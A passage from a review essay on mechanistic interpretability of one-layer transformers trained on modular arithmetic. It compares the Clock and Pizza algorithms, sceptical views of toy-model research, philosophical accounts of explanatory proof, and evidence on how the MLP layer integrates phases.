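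The wider theory also helped to correct the mistaken impression that networks learn a messier algorithm for multiplication modulo a prime than for addition. Earlier researchers had formed that impression after finding that the multiplication networks used every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that these researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order.

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power of 3 and 5 is the fifth, 4 × 5 is the ninth. The powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth equals the third, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Replacing each number with its exponent, known as its discrete logarithm, turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6.

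Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same set-up that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The embedding had no key frequencies when the numbers were in their usual order, but it had four (2, 8, 47 and 56) when they were sorted by their exponents. Sorting them this way also showed that 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of the random seeds for 113.

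This result is entirely observational, since Nguyen reports spectra and plots of neuron activity but no ablations. The spectra also don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Still, checking every input to the addition and multiplication networks would give two unrelated tables of correct answers, while group theory supplies the relabelling that connects them.

### What a wide account leaves out

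The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, provided the patterns are strict enough to rule things out. Approximate cosets are probably not strict enough, because their definition allows a run of neighbours to be any length. McCracken and colleagues prove that wave-shaped neurons with ReLU are active only on approximate cosets, but they also note that any wave would satisfy this theorem. Most of the explanation therefore comes from the finding that the neurons are waves.

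Their treatment of exact cosets raises the same worry. In 100,000 runs for modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, networks learned all frequencies about equally often, just as they did for the prime 89. This lack of preference led the researchers to the idea of approximate cosets. In another 5,000 runs, for modulus 66, networks did prefer frequencies that give exact cosets, and the researchers count this as strong evidence that networks tend to follow the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Perhaps both conclusions are right, since a circle with exact cosets can need fewer neurons, but an account that fits either result didn't predict which would occur.

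Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework in *Evaluating Explanations* helps to state the trade-off. They call an explanation precise if it concentrates its predictions on a small part of what could happen, and they split precision into two components. *Power* is how well the explanation predicts each observation separately. *Unification* is how much it gains by connecting them. For two observations x and y, the gain is the average of

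log [ P(x and y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

with all the probabilities taken from the explanation.

For example, let x be the frequency of one neuron's input weights in a p = 59 network, and y the frequency of its output weights. Suppose all 29 frequencies are equally likely. If x and y were unrelated, each particular pair would have a 1 in 841 chance. The wave account requires them to match, so each matching pair has a 1 in 29 chance. The ratio is 29, a gain of about 4.9 bits per neuron. But the account has no more power than before, because the chance of guessing the input frequency alone is still 1 in 29. Similarly, knowing only that a network uses three of the 29 frequencies leaves 3,654 possible sets.

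Two of their other virtues give opposite results here. An explanation is *fruitful* if it succeeds on data that were not available when someone proposed it. The logarithmic curve is fairly fruitful, and so is the theory of groups in the case of multiplication. An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes to it make it worse. Approximate cosets do badly on this, because one can adjust their length to fit a neuron, and δ and ρ to fit the curve.

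Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability has neglected unification and general laws, and they criticise circuit explanations for treating each circuit in isolation. Their criticism is a good reason to look for accounts like this one, but it doesn't make up for a lack of detail about individual networks. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, but so far they have tested only addition. For permutations, they rely on the coset account whose verifier returned 0% for every network discussed in the third view.

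The missing detail matters even for the frequency theorem, because the theorem uses the Clock's formula for the logits, not the Pizza's. On circles 17, 3 and 44, the Clock's margins are well above the 0.3 required for three frequencies at δ = 0.1, but the Pizza's margin for 20 + 46, without the partner circles, is well below 0.3. Anyone who used the theorem to decide how many circles a Pizza needs would be too optimistic about the pairs the Pizza is most likely to get wrong.

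## The sceptical view: a full check already gives all that is needed

The four views so far all assume that a full check leaves something out, though they disagree about what. A sceptic can reply that the network adds correctly on all 12,769 pairs, that nobody can give it any other pair, and that further study only satisfies curiosity. Published critics rarely put it so bluntly. Most write about toy tasks (small artificial problems chosen for study) in general and don't mention modular addition.

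Stephen Casper was a PhD student at MIT when he wrote the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence in 2023. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he complains of "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick models and tasks that suit their methods. He counts the p = 113 network among the toy examples. He credits Nanda and colleagues with leaving little room for doubt about how their network works, but he asks what such an explanation is good for.

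### The answers are exact and the explanation is approximate

A full check is exact, whereas the formulas for the p = 113 network reproduce its logits and neurons only approximately. The Clock formula also gives the right sum for every pair, so it can never predict a mistake. In the 575-lab run, it misses all of the roughly 14 wrong sums that a full check lists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a general version of this argument about large AI systems in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to compress the model, and that compression loses the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. They add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, we probably didn't need such a complex model. One line of code can do the addition network's job, so by their argument researchers can't use its neat explanation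 to predict what they will find in models that people do need.

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation may leave out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, one side holds that it may be enough to explain an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. The other replies that a rough explanation can score well and still miss whatever makes the model clever, and suggests that explanations of large models need to cover about 99% of performance.

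Modular addition does fairly well by either standard. Removing everything but the key frequencies from the logits didn't hurt the p = 113 network's performance, so the unexplained part doesn't seem to add any skill. The list of answers is exact, but it doesn't show what a neuron does, and for that question an approximate account is the only one available. The full check is still the better way to find out which sums a network gets wrong.

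### The researchers knew what to look for

The researchers already knew that the network was adding modulo 113, and the mathematics of waves was about two hundred years old. Casper considers this an unrealistic advantage, because people can easily think of mechanisms for a problem they could have programmed themselves, while neural networks are useful for problems that nobody knows how to program.

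To remove the advantage, Casper set two challenges in February 2023. Each supplied a trained network but not the rule behind its training labels, and the solver had to recover the rule and explain the mechanism. One network closely resembled the p = 113 network. It was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112, but it output only 0 or 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who report their work in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, needed about 24 working hours for the basic solution.

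The challenge came with a full check, a 113 × 113 picture of the network's answers beside a picture of the correct ones. The network was right on 98.6% of pairs. The pictures didn't show how it produced its answers, and several people who tried the challenges got stuck.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network relied mostly on two filters. Each filter adds a stored value for the first number to a stored value for the second, and passes the pair if the total is beyond a threshold. The network answers 1 if both filters pass. Attention contributed little, since fixing it at its average still left 92.7% of answers correct. The MLP layer did little more than combine the two filters. On this account, the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in compressed form and had never learned the rule. The rule turned out to be an odd mixture of conditions, one of which compares x² with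 200√y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't expect knowing the rule to help them predict the network's behaviour.

So it is possible to explain a network of this kind without knowing the formula behind its task, which answers the objection as stated. But the solution they found was much less elegant than the Clock. Casper accepted it "with an asterisk" and took it as evidence that networks often interpolate between examples rather than develop a coherent algorithm. If he is right, the p = 113 result would be a poor model of what to look for elsewhere. He also pointed out that the solution doesn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries in the picture, a pattern that the check revealed.

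The other challenge used an image classifier whose labels depended on each image's distance from one particular image. Casper considers the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, because the network contained detectors for that image. But one person, helped by a hint, found the rule just by experimenting with the model, without looking inside it.

Knowing the task helped less with modular arithmetic than one might think. It didn't lead anyone to expect the Pizza algorithm as well as the Clock algorithm, and researchers who knew that a network was multiplying still missed its key frequencies until Nguyen reordered the numbers.

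### Testing the explanation took a full check anyway

Much of the evidence for the Clock came from running the network on every input pair. If researchers need that full check to confirm the explanation, the explanation can seem to add nothing useful. Neither Casper nor Hendrycks and Hiscott raise this objection, but it follows from how Nanda and colleagues gathered their evidence.

The sceptical view does not account for some of the evidence. The waves in the output weights are visible without running the network on any input, and the verifiers of Wu and colleagues certify some networks with less computation than a full check.

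A test that runs every input can also depend on more than the network's answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation of the network is right. Under their explanation, only two of 128 directions mattered, and within those two, only which side of the threshold a value fell on. They filled the other 126 directions with values from random inputs and swapped values in the two that mattered whenever the explanation allowed it. The network still got 94.1% of pairs right, down from 98.6%. A network that gave the same answers through a different mechanism could have failed this test.

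The objection does expose one weakness. Once researchers have used all 12,769 pairs to develop an explanation, they have no new pairs to test it on. To show what *Evaluating Explanations* calls fruitfulness, the explanation has to succeed with untried interventions or with other networks.

### No decision depended on it

Casper told Filan (2023) on the podcast AXRP that exploring what networks do can be very valuable, but only indirectly, and that it is hard to know whether the knowledge was useful until someone applies it. He has proposed judging interpretability tools by whether they help people predict how a system will handle interesting inputs, control it by changing its parameters, or replace it with something simpler.

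Modular addition is an awkward case for all three. The full check already gives the network's output for every input. The simpler replacement is to add the numbers and take the remainder, which people already knew how to do before the research began. There is also no need to control a network that only does modular addition.

Nanda has moved some way towards this position. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gives up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It recommends choosing tasks with a measurable result, trying the simplest method first and stopping if it works. For modular addition, the simplest method is the full check. The team excludes toy models from the settings it considers robustly useful, because they are so artificial that a researcher may study quirks that don't generalise. The team thinks good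 projects on toy models are still possible, but holds them to a higher standard.

The team also thinks that most findings about models unlike future ones matter more for showing which methods work than for what they reveal about those models. It would be reasonable to use the addition networks to test methods, because researchers know an unusual amount about them and can easily tell when a new method gives a wrong result.

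Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism helps when behaviour alone can't show which hypothesis is right, and that someone who knows why a safety technique works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. He compares this to finding a fault with a debugger, which shows a program's internal state directly, instead of printing one value at a time. He sees small models as a step towards this aim, since what researchers learn from fully understanding one should help with the next. His examples are language models. One commenter objected that a person could never keep all the detail of a large system in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is in effect doing pragmatic interpretability.

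Others defend research without an immediate use. A commenter on Casper's retrospective argued that toy problems are easy to repeat and isolate one difficulty at a time, which suits immature methods. Another commenter, replying to the DeepMind team, asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. Christopher Potts goes further in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, claiming that deep causal theories always lead to transformative new techniques. It is hard to believe that they always do, and Potts himself wants more work on problems that really matter and less on toy ones.

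At least one prominent critic of interpretability has softened their view. Charbel-Raphaël attacked the usual arguments for the field's usefulness in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, but later wrote that some of those claims were now incorrect. The main reason was sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features from a network's activity, so this change of view lends little support to the modular addition work.

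The sceptic seems to be right on this point so far. The replies rest on the expectation that the knowledge will be useful later. That may be a reasonable expectation, but none of the replies includes an example of a decision that would have gone differently without the Clock.

### Can a complete verification lack anything?

Even if the sceptic is right about usefulness, the algorithm could still explain something that the check only confirms. In the same interview, Filan compared an unintuitive network to a pattern in mathematics that looks random until somebody finds an understandable proof. Philosophers of mathematics have long argued about whether some proofs explain a theorem while others only establish it.

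The philosopher Marc Lange discusses an example with very few cases. Take any row, column or main diagonal of the 1-to-9 keys on a calculator, and type its three digits forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides all of them. Sixteen divisions prove this completely, but they leave the impression of a coincidence. A second proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

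1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 is 33 × 37. Now all sixteen cases have the same reason. Lange's view is that an explanatory proof starts from a striking feature of the result, here that every case comes out alike, and traces it to a similar feature of the set-up. Where a result has no striking feature, he thinks there is nothing for such a proof to explain.

When only one circle is left, a list of all 3,481 results shows that the constant-attention network fails at particular values of a − b. The Pizza similarly explains all these failures with one reason, that the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle.

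Mark Steiner proposed a different test in 1978. He argued that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises the object in question, so that changing the object shows how the result changes. The proof that √2 is irrational is an example. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But the prime 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a² and an odd number of times in that of 2b², so they can't be equal. The same proof works for √3 with the prime 3. It fails for √4, which is rational, because 4 contributes two 2s, so both counts are even.

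The Clock formula passes a test of this kind. One circle is enough to identify a sum modulo 113, but not with modulus 15 and frequency 5, because five numbers then share each position on the circle and the right answer ties with four others. The formula shows where and why one circle fails, which a full check for p = 113 does not reveal.

The best-known brute-force proof is of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations and had a computer check them. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no person could survey the whole argument, so accepting it was partly like accepting an experiment. Later work reduced the configurations to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking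 program verified in full. This left little doubt that the theorem was true, but people could still reasonably ask why the number was four.

Some philosophers doubt that such a question has an answer beyond the proof. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that a proof is explanatory only relative to what the person asking wants to know. They found it hard to see how someone could fully understand certain proofs and still ask why the theorem was true. Mark Zelcer has since argued that there is no good reason to believe in mathematical explanation. If they are right, the sixteen divisions leave out only what a particular reader happened to be curious about, and the sceptic can argue the same for the 12,769 sums.

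The comparison with mathematics helps the sceptic less than it appears to, because a trained network is a physical thing produced by training. It could easily have turned out differently, as 575-lab's two runs with the same set-up did, whereas the square root of 2 could not have been a fraction. Why a network gets every sum right is therefore partly a question about causes, and researchers can test an answer by changing the training or removing a circle. Mathematical explanations cannot be tested this way, since nobody can remove a factor from 1221. Someone who denies that any proof is explanatory can still accept that networks have causal explanations.

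*Evaluating Explanations* gives an example from outside mathematics. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a general law, while "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true only by coincidence. Checking every board member would settle whether they were all bald, but it would not reveal whether there was any reason for it.

The calculator numbers also differ from the network in a way that favours the sceptic. The algebra behind them both explains and proves the result, so the sixteen divisions are unnecessary. The Clock derivation proves only that the *formula* gives the right sum for every pair. Whether a particular set of weights follows the formula closely enough is an empirical question, and anyone who needs to be certain that the p = 113 network makes no mistakes still has to run the 12,769 pairs.

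## Does the account explain the middle layer or only record its outputs?

Yip and colleagues, who also take these networks apart, objected in 2024 that neither the Clock nor the Pizza explains how the MLP layer turns its inputs into its outputs. For the Clock, Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the layer. For the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues showed that the angle of the midpoint goes in and twice that angle comes out. Both groups confirmed the link by running every input, a full check of one layer that Yip and colleagues call a "null interpretation".

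Zhong and colleagues showed how a few absolute values can double an angle, but they also reported that trained networks use something more complicated. For the 44 neurons they traced in one network, they printed every formula, such as ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), and the weights that combine them. When they plotted the total, it formed a wave, but the list of formulas and weights doesn't show why. Yip, Agrawal and Gross's poster, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, shows this list beside their own picture of such a layer, a row of rectangles under a curve.

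The gap is a problem for every view that values the algorithm. With constant attention, the MLP layer is the only place where a and b combine into more than their separate effects, so an account that skips it hasn't explained how the network adds. The account also relies on a step that nobody has traced to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. It saves no work on that step, because recording the outputs means running the layer's roughly 131,000 weights on all 3,481 pairs for p = 59, which takes about 456 million multiplications. A record of one layer's outputs also doesn't carry over to another network. The sceptic could fairly reply that the explanation itself includes checking every input at this layer.

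### Neurons as rectangles

Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with constant attention for p = 59. (This is attention rate 0 on Zhong and colleagues' scale, which Yip and colleagues describe in reverse.) The one network they studied closely used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

The middle layer has a regular structure that is visible in the weights. Each neuron has one main frequency, k. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and one accounts for more than 98% of the variation in the output weights, and these two frequencies almost always match. With w = 2πk/p, the neuron receives the wave cos(wa + φ) from the number a and cos(wb + φ) from b, where the angle φ is the neuron's phase, which fixes where its wave peaks. Its output weight for a candidate c is cos(wc + ψ), and ψ is almost exactly 2φ. Among neurons of the same frequency,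 the phases are spread around the whole circle.

Averaging the two incoming waves gives

½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron of this frequency. Its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre and can be moved outside the ReLU. The sign has to stay inside, but it is harmless because the output weight depends on the doubled phase, 2φ. A negative sign flips the wave inside the ReLU, which is the same as adding half a turn to φ. That adds a full turn to 2φ, so the output weight stays the same, and a neuron on the opposite side of the circle contributes instead.

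What remains is a sum over neurons. With many neurons, the sum is close to an integral over all phases. Write s for w(a+b)/2 and t for wc:

I = ∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The output wave becomes cos(t − 2s)·cos 2θ − sin(t − 2s)·sin 2θ.
2. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. It is symmetric about zero, while sin 2θ is antisymmetric, so the sine term cancels.
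3. The rest is cos(t − 2s) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. Since cos θ · cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), that integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.
4. Because 2s = w(a+b), the result is I = (2/3)·cos(w(a+b−c)).

Restoring the distance factor gives the Pizza's logit, scaled by 2/3. The scale is the same for every pair and candidate, so it doesn't change which answer has the highest logit.

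A real layer can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues sort the neurons by phase and draw each as a rectangle whose width is the neuron's overall weight and whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase. Suppose there are twelve neurons, 30 degrees apart and equally strong, and take a + b = c = 0. Seven of them output nothing. The other five have heights 1, 0.433, 0.433, −0.25 and −0.25, and with a width of π/6 their total area is 0.715. The exact integral is 0.667, so even twelve neurons come within 8% of it.

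No neuron in this scheme represents the sum or any part of it. In the 2024 workshop paper that shares the poster's title, Yip and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons are not just switches that detect features, since many of them together can produce a continuous quantity.

The integral also makes sense of a later result. As the first view described, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* replaced the ReLU in a trained p = 23 network with other functions, and some left it perfect while others ruined it. Putting each function into the integral in place of ReLU gives:

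| Function applied to x | Integral of f(cos θ)·cos 2θ over the full circle | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no swap) | 0.67 | 100% |
| Absolute value | 1.33 | 100% |
| Square | 1.57 | 100% |
| Exponential | 0.85 | 100% |
| x unchanged | 0 | 4.1% |
| Cube | 0 | 3.6% |

The swaps fail exactly where the integral is zero. A record of the original layer's outputs would have given no hint of this.

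The doubled phase is easier to understand if a and b can have different phases. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, a blog post, proposes a formula in which the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. If both numbers share one embedding, their phases are equal and add up to 2φ. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* derives the doubling from training, for neurons that square their inputs. The input and output phases rotate in opposite directions until ψ equals 2φ. If the phases start uniformly random, they also end uniformly spread in the limit of very many neurons, as the integral requires.

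### How close the layer comes

Yip and colleagues tested the account by measuring how far the rectangles are from the integral, and then asked how much of this they could prove without running the inputs. They tested only the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, because the x/2 part integrates to zero and the whole 2/3 therefore comes from |x|/2.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
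| Actual error, found by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The errors are measured as fractions of the integral's average size. Guessing zero every time would give an error of 1, so all four bounds carry some information.

The bound works because the curve is never steeper than 2, so within a rectangle it can differ from the neuron's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum differences requires only the rectangles' widths and phases, not a, b or c, so one short calculation covers every pair and every candidate. The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A further term, between 0.07 and 0.16, covers output phases that aren't exactly doubled. Because the curve for the |x|/2 half repeats after half a turn, Yip and colleagues also laid one half of the circle over the other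 and used narrower rectangles, which lowered the bound for frequency 12 from 0.86 to 0.70.

Still, the bounds are roughly eleven to sixteen times the actual errors, because they assume that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and that no two errors cancel. The same kind of worst-case assumptions made the low-compute bounds in the third view useless.

The neurons' phases make the layer's small error rather surprising. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which means about 116 neurons round the circle. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, about as uneven as if the phases were random. The sum over 116 equally strong neurons would typically miss the integral by about 0.3 on the table's scale if their phases were random, and by less than 0.001 if they were evenly spaced. The real layer misses by 0.05, so its phases and weights must compensate for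 each other, perhaps with stronger neurons next to the wider gaps.

Yip and colleagues can see some of this compensation. Where the rectangles are too crowded in one stretch and too sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel. But they found no efficient way to calculate how much they cancel, and they say they don't completely understand the integration. They have explained why the layer outputs a wave, but they still know that the wave is accurate to within 5% only from running every input.

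### The other 150 networks

The analysis covered 151 networks, the original and 150 more with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights (leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant). Another 27 had mismatches in fewer than ten of their 512 neurons, and the remaining 24 had mismatches in ten or more.

Of the 100 good networks, 78 had output phases close to double the input phases at every key frequency. Only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases, which required the average gap to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. This test is lenient, since random phases would often pass it.

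Yip and colleagues calculated error bounds only for the 100 good networks, which had 358 circles in total. On 295 circles (82%), all the actual errors were below 0.1. For those circles, the median bound was 47% of the error from guessing zero, and 99% of the bounds were below that error. So the account holds for most circles in about two thirds of the networks. The other 51 networks have no bounds, so it would be wrong to count them as successes or failures.

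### From one layer to the whole network

None of these figures guarantees accuracy. They leave out the x/2 half of ReLU, the weaker waves in each neuron, the biases and the direct path around the layer. Even without those, the bounds are too loose to rule out a wrong answer. Suppose the four frequencies in the closely studied network are equally strong. When a = b, which suits the Pizza best, the right answer scores 4 and the next highest scores 1.9, a lead of 2.1. The proven bounds would allow errors large enough to close a lead of 2.8. Yip and colleagues list what a complete proof would need, starting with a compact description of all the weights and a bound on everything the description misses.

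Nobody seems to have published such a proof for a trained modular addition network since. The proof by Wu and colleagues covers a whole network, but for permutations, and its method doesn't transfer easily because it requires a neuron for every pair of points in a set that the group's moves rearrange. On a circle for p = 59, the smallest such set is all 59 positions, so one circle would need 3,481 neurons, but these networks have only 512 for all their circles. They may only be able to approximate the sum. Wu and colleagues similarly speculate that, where some pairs had no neuron and the proof failed, their network was approximating the full sum by an integral.

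Other proofs concern idealised networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows that a ReLU layer whose input weights are perfect waves, with independent random phases for a and b, gets a sum right with probability approaching 1 as neurons are added. The independent phases average out the dependence on a − b, which removes the Pizza's weakness. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves a similar result that also covers input weights shaped like square waves. Neither proof certifies a particular set of trained weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that accuracy proofs based on explanations are still limited to small models.

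### Why a Pizza network's logits look like a Clock's

If the MLP layer computes the Pizza, the logits should fit the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues found that they fit the Clock better. These are the shares of variance explained in the closely studied network:

| Logits | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Contribution of the absolute-value half of ReLU only | 0.99 | 0.85 |

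The layer does run the Pizza algorithm, but something else changes the result through the half of ReLU that was supposed to contribute nothing.

The cause is a weaker second wave in each neuron's input. It almost always has twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have some 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have some 15, because 44 and 15 trace the same circle for p = 59. Its phase is 2φ plus half a turn. If β is its strength, averaging the waves from a and b gives

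−β · cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)

The main wave goes round once as φ does, while the output wave goes round twice, so in the x/2 half their product cancels over the whole circle. The second wave goes round twice as well, so its product with the output wave survives. Integrating over φ leaves

−(π/2)β · cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This has the same form as the contribution of the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found, so it also supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza is weakest.

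Together the two terms multiply the Clock's logit by

C·|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − D·cos(w(a−b))

where C and D are the strengths of the main and secondary contributions. For a single circle, a D of about 0.35 times C would give fits of 0.98 for the Clock and 0.88 for the Pizza, close to the reported figures. With that ratio and C = 1, the factor changes as follows:

| Angle between a and b | Pizza alone | With the second wave |
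|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.35 |

The second wave lowers the factor for the strongest pairs and raises it for the weakest. This makes the factor flat enough to be mistaken for the Clock's, which is constant.

This helps reconcile the result with the 99% fit to the Pizza that Zhong and colleagues reported. They measured the fit after isolating one circle, which deletes its partner at twice the frequency, and therefore the correction. They had also judged the partners unimportant because removing them hardly changed the accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so a correction can change all the logits but few of the answers.

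The two groups' networks may also differ. Zhong and colleagues suspected that weight decay makes a network rely less on the partners, and they used weight decay 200 times as strong as Yip and colleagues did. That could explain why the partners looked minor in one case and decisive in the other. Training the same network with several strengths of weight decay would test this explanation.

The second wave is common in the other networks too. In about 84% of neurons, the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency, and its phase usually followed the same rule. It is less clear why training produces this wave. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency developed small amounts of others, but in the input weights these were at three and five times the original frequency, not at twice. Zhong and colleagues' guess that the partners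 form to compensate for the weak pairs fits what the second wave does, though nobody has derived it from the training process.

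## Are Clock and Pizza two algorithms or one?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with constant attention mostly run the Pizza and networks with learned attention mostly run the Clock. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, Gavin McCracken and colleagues reply in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that both kinds of network run the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the second view no longer has its main example of two algorithms that give the same answers. The conference version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Zhong and colleagues don't seem to have published a response.

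### Discs and tori

The argument concerns what a neuron receives before it applies ReLU. A *simple neuron* of frequency k receives one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + χ)

Here w is 2πk/p as before, and the phases φ and χ can differ. The researchers group the neurons by frequency and examine the shape that each group's inputs form across all pairs (a, b).

Suppose first that φ = χ in every neuron. The input is then

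(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) · cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) · sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. The neurons receive only these two numbers, however many neurons there are. The 3,481 pairs for p = 59 fill a disc.

If φ and χ are independent, the neurons receive cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) as four separate numbers instead of the sums in brackets. These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another, so each pair (a, b) is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding a's coordinates to b's turns the torus back into the disc.

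The paper's theorem presents these as the only two cases, but a disc also arises when χ differs from φ by the same amount in every neuron. This disc is made from a's circle and a rotated copy of b's. Zhong and colleagues had seen such a rotated Pizza when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings.

### Why the Clock's circle can't appear

The Clock's point has coordinates cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). No weighted sum of simple neurons' inputs can produce it, because such a sum always has the form g(a) + h(b), where changing a has the same effect whatever b is. In the Clock's coordinates, the effect of changing a depends on b. Moving the angle wa from 0 to 180 degrees changes cos(w(a+b)) from 1 to −1 if wb is 0 degrees, but from −1 to 1 if wb is 180 degrees.

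So if the neurons are simple, the network can't be using the Clock, and the dispute is about whether they are simple. With constant attention, the neurons can only receive the added effects of a and b, but with learned attention, whether they are simple has to be checked by observation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that simple neurons fit the first layer well in both kinds of transformer.

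An appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks are exceptions, because they also receive a wave in a + b, the Clock's kind of term. The researchers think attention multiplies the inputs too weakly to give every neuron this term.

The theorem also applies only to what enters the first layer of neurons. Nanda and colleagues found waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs, and ReLU can produce such waves even when the neurons are simple. For a simple neuron with equal phases and no added constant, single waves account for about 74% of the variance in the output, and products of a wave in a and a wave in b account for another 22%. A formula with both kinds of term would therefore explain about 96%, more than the 85% that Nanda and colleagues reported for most neurons. So their fits don't show that the network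 multiplied waves in a and b before the ReLU.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the Clock's multiplication to attention, while Yip and colleagues describe a Clock whose MLP layer multiplies its inputs. The theorem counts against the first description but not the second.

### What the first layer receives

To test the theory, the researchers downloaded the two networks Zhong and colleagues had published and examined one frequency in each (17 with constant attention, 21 with learned attention). In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. That figure rules out a torus but not the Clock, whose circle also lies in a plane. Plots of the points are better evidence, because they show a filled disc in both networks and look almost the same.

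The 99% figure also limits how far the phases can differ. If φ and χ differ by an angle δ that varies randomly around zero, a fraction sin²(δ/2) of the variance lies outside the plane of the disc. That fraction stays below 1% only if the typical difference is less than about 11 degrees, or roughly two of the 59 positions on the circle.

The neurons' outputs were also similar. In both networks, the group's total output was highest when a = b and fell as the two numbers moved apart. This follows from the disc, since for evenly spread phases the total is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the Pizza's factor. The researchers infer that the logits of both networks must also depend on a − b. But the output weights can combine the neurons so that most of this dependence cancels, as in the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, whose logits look like a Clock's.

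For a larger comparison, the researchers trained new networks of four kinds: the two transformers, a network without attention that adds the embeddings, and another that receives them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) at which it was most active. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b, so the spread of the peaks shows how well the phases agree. As a second estimate, they used the centre of mass of each neuron's activity. The table gives the distance between the resulting distributions, where zero means that they are identical:

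| Networks compared | Peaks | Centres of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Side by side and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Side by side and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Side by side and added embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

A figure caption in the paper gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the first row. With either set of values, the two transformers are much closer to each other than to the side-by-side network. The two transformers are not identical, since even the smallest difference was statistically significant.

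The paper is also inconsistent about the number of networks. The main text mentions 703 networks drawn from the four kinds, but the appendix twice gives 703 of each, which would total 2,812. The appendix is probably right, because 703 is not divisible by four and the main text elsewhere refers to thousands of trained networks.

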